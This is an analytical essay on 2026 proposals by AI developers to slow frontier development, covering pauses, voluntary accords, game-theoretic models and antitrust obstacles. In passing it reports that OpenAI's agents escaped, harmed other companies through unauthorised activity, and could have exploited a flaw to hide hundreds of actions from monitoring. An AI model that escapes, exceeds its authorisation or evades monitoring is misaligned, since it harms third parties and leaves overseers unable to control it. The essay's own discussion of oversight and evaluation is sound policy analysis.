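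Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second depended on other companies and, for some forms of coordination, on government support.

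Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace. Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators access. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's general direction.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their own models because nobody will buy a dangerous product. In a contest model, this would mean that the developer causing the danger bears the resulting loss, so no agreement is necessary. This may be true when an AI model harms its own users. But the victims of OpenAI's agents were other companies, and a customer who only wants a capable model has little reason to punish OpenAI for harming them.

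On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The promises are voluntary, no court can enforce them, and they include no limit on speed. In Gan's model, requiring developers to spend more on safety without limiting their speed makes them race harder.

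A few days earlier, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a dialogue on advanced AI. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. So far, the two countries have agreed to talk, which makes it easier to warn each other about an accident but doesn't commit either to slowing AI development.

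### What followed by early December

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposed principles for a law and described what Anthropic had done on its own. The company had moved pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay, as La Nación reported in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. But he presented the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, as Diario TI noted in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA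 de frontera*.

Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. This would limit only the progress that comes from each new model helping to build the next. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait up to six, and a 90-day wait up to four. The wait would matter a great deal if AI systems could build their successors in a week, but hardly at all if each generation took a year to build. Older models could still do research during the wait, so progress wouldn't stop.

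The proposed law would also let a government agency block the training of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards had not improved to match. Diario TI notes that Amodei suggests no values for these thresholds. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to prove that their safeguards were sufficient, but Altman and Brockman give no values for the thresholds either.

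Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws or real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The developers who say they fear a shared disaster were asking for rules from a government led by Trump, who had dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity as a "HOAX", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

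### Why the developers held back

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's pauses is that it feared its own models. Both pauses followed escapes, and the September one covered testing and internal work that customers would never have noticed. Training resumed once OpenAI had repaired the flaws. This explanation fits Anthropic's November delay less well because no incident came just before it. However, Amodei had been warning since September that an accident like OpenAI's could happen at any company.

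The companies also had reasons to worry about lawsuits and their reputations. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them might sue. Both companies had been preparing to sell shares to the public. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had put off its sale while it worked on safety. Anthropic went ahead with its sale on 19 November, raised $81.3 billion, and announced the training delay 11 days later. This timing is weak evidence about whether Anthropic wanted to impress investors with its caution. It could have announced the delay before the sale if it had wanted to do that, but investors might also have disliked the news.

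David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of science and technology advisers, sees Amodei's plan as a strategy against competitors and calls it regulatory capture, meaning that large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A common limit on speed might well help the companies that ask for it. A leader would have less to fear from those behind it, and a company that was slipping would have more time to catch up. The calls for legislation are consistent with this explanation, but the pauses are harder to explain this way because they slowed only the company that paused. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company might accept that disadvantage to make its calls for legislation more convincing. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as a demonstration of its belief in the principles he proposes.

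Amodei also hopes to influence competitors by example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that one firm's caution can lead others to slow down, although through a different mechanism. Amodei's evidence comes from his own recruiting experience and concerns safety practices, which a rival can copy without slowing down.

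These explanations can all be true at once. A company can be afraid of its model, worried about lawsuits and pleased that a new law would burden its rivals.

### Which game the developers are playing

A few months of conduct is not enough to show which game the developers are playing. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but the pressure that the employees described in July would also exist in a stag hunt if each company expected the others to race.

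Anthropic's conditional offer also fits both games. Its behavior would differ between them only once its rivals had slowed down and it had a chance to break the agreement, and so far there has been no agreement. A developer in a Deadlock could even make the same offer for appearances if it expected the others to refuse.

OpenAI's solo pauses could be consistent with developers normally facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody restrains alone, because a model that keeps escaping changes the payoffs. For 11 days in September, OpenAI may have had more to lose by continuing than by stopping, whatever its rivals did. The original incentives could have returned after the repairs.

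The pauses probably also did little to reduce the developers' chances of beating their rivals. In Gan's model, a developer has a 50 percent chance of beating an equal rival, which falls to 49.3 percent if it finishes 11 days later and 47.4 percent if it finishes six weeks later. These figures depend on Gan's assumption about how decisive a lead is, and Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial", so the real effect may be larger. Still, a company's willingness to give up a few weeks is weak evidence of whether it would give up a year.

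Better evidence would come from a developer that could race without its rivals noticing and knew they had slowed down. If it still held back, that would suggest a stag hunt.

### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

On 18 September, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and had made the customers' paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs trace the agreement to the July statement. They object to competitors agreeing that they should all slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

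American antitrust law makes the same distinction. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without considering its benefits, and Felstead warns that they could treat a joint pause as such an agreement. Even if a court weighed the benefits, safety might not count as one. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. AI catastrophes might persuade judges to be more lenient, but a company that relied on this would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

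In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. According to Felstead, the legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, moderate if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and high if the companies sign an agreement with each other. Verification, notification and consequences for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help prove in court that an agreement exists.

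Antitrust law would therefore be less of an obstacle in a stag hunt, where each company could publish trustworthy evidence of its own restraint and then decide separately to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies might need a contract with fines, the kind of agreement most exposed to an antitrust claim.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

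Sacks has gone further and called the request a pretext for building a cartel. He also argues that risk assessments and audits have fixed costs that big companies can absorb but small ones can't. Contest models partly support the suspicion of a cartel, because in them rivals that agree to spend less keep more of the prize even if nobody is any safer. Higher profits for the members are therefore not evidence that safety requires an agreement.

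David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees, arguing that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the law already protects them. A disaster that shut down the industry would leave customers with less to buy. Amodei also proposes that his law apply only to frontier companies, which partly answers the complaint about small companies.

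Roger Alford, who also used to work in the antitrust division, warns that companies break the law if they agree not to improve their products, and that an agreement to withhold safety measures might count. Clubic compares this to a group of European carmakers that worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. A shared safety standard could create the same problem if AI developers promised one another not to exceed it.

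Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Unlike an exemption for private agreements, such a law would also have the limits set by people who don't profit from them. He considers it the least likely outcome in the near term.

### Developers outside any agreement

Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although in September Hassabis had supported a slower pace. Google may have trained the models before then, so the releases don't show whether its research slowed. But they suggest that a company can endorse restraint and still release products quickly.

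A legal limit could cover American companies, but Chinese developers are harder to include. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. In his September essay, he hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research, and taking that long could use up the whole lead. The lead might last longer than it appears, because the developers behind would have less to copy, as in Gan's example of a country that pauses alone.

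Amodei therefore combines his call for coordination with export controls on chips. In a separate essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must keep their lead in computing power. The export controls would give the United States more time to respond if China broke an agreement, but they also give China less reason to sign one. China Daily, a state newspaper, described the proposed coordination as a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

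Open-weight models raise a separate difficulty because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone can download the model and change it. No agreement can recall those copies, and the developer's evaluators can't see what other people do with them. Anthropic did not sign a letter supporting open-weight models that circulated before the July statement, but the programmer Simon Willison notes that the company says it has never advocated banning them. It asks instead for action against large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If outsiders can copy frontier models this way, slowing frontier development also slows the outsiders to some extent.

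### What competitors cannot see

If AI developers keep their most capable models internal, rivals may not notice a broken promise of restraint. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their strongest internal models, according to Ya Libnan. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which kept it from customers but didn't necessarily stop the company from using it for research. The more often companies withhold models for safety, the less rivals can learn about their progress from their products. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer gap between development and deployment makes cheating more profitable.

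OpenAI has complained about making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. To make comparison easier, it decided to publish its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. OpenAI calls it the closest approximation to a model's IQ. Scores from different companies are comparable only if the companies test on the same text, and a company could hide its progress by delaying publication.

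Evaluators inside the companies could help more. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let them in but haven't given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

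An evaluator who finds a security flaw can report it to the company, which has a strong reason to fix it. For a company's restraint to depend on how its rivals respond, evaluators would also have to tell competitors how fast the company is advancing. Under Amodei's September plan, evaluators would check safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether models behave as intended, but no company has yet made a commitment about speed that evaluators could compare with a rival's.
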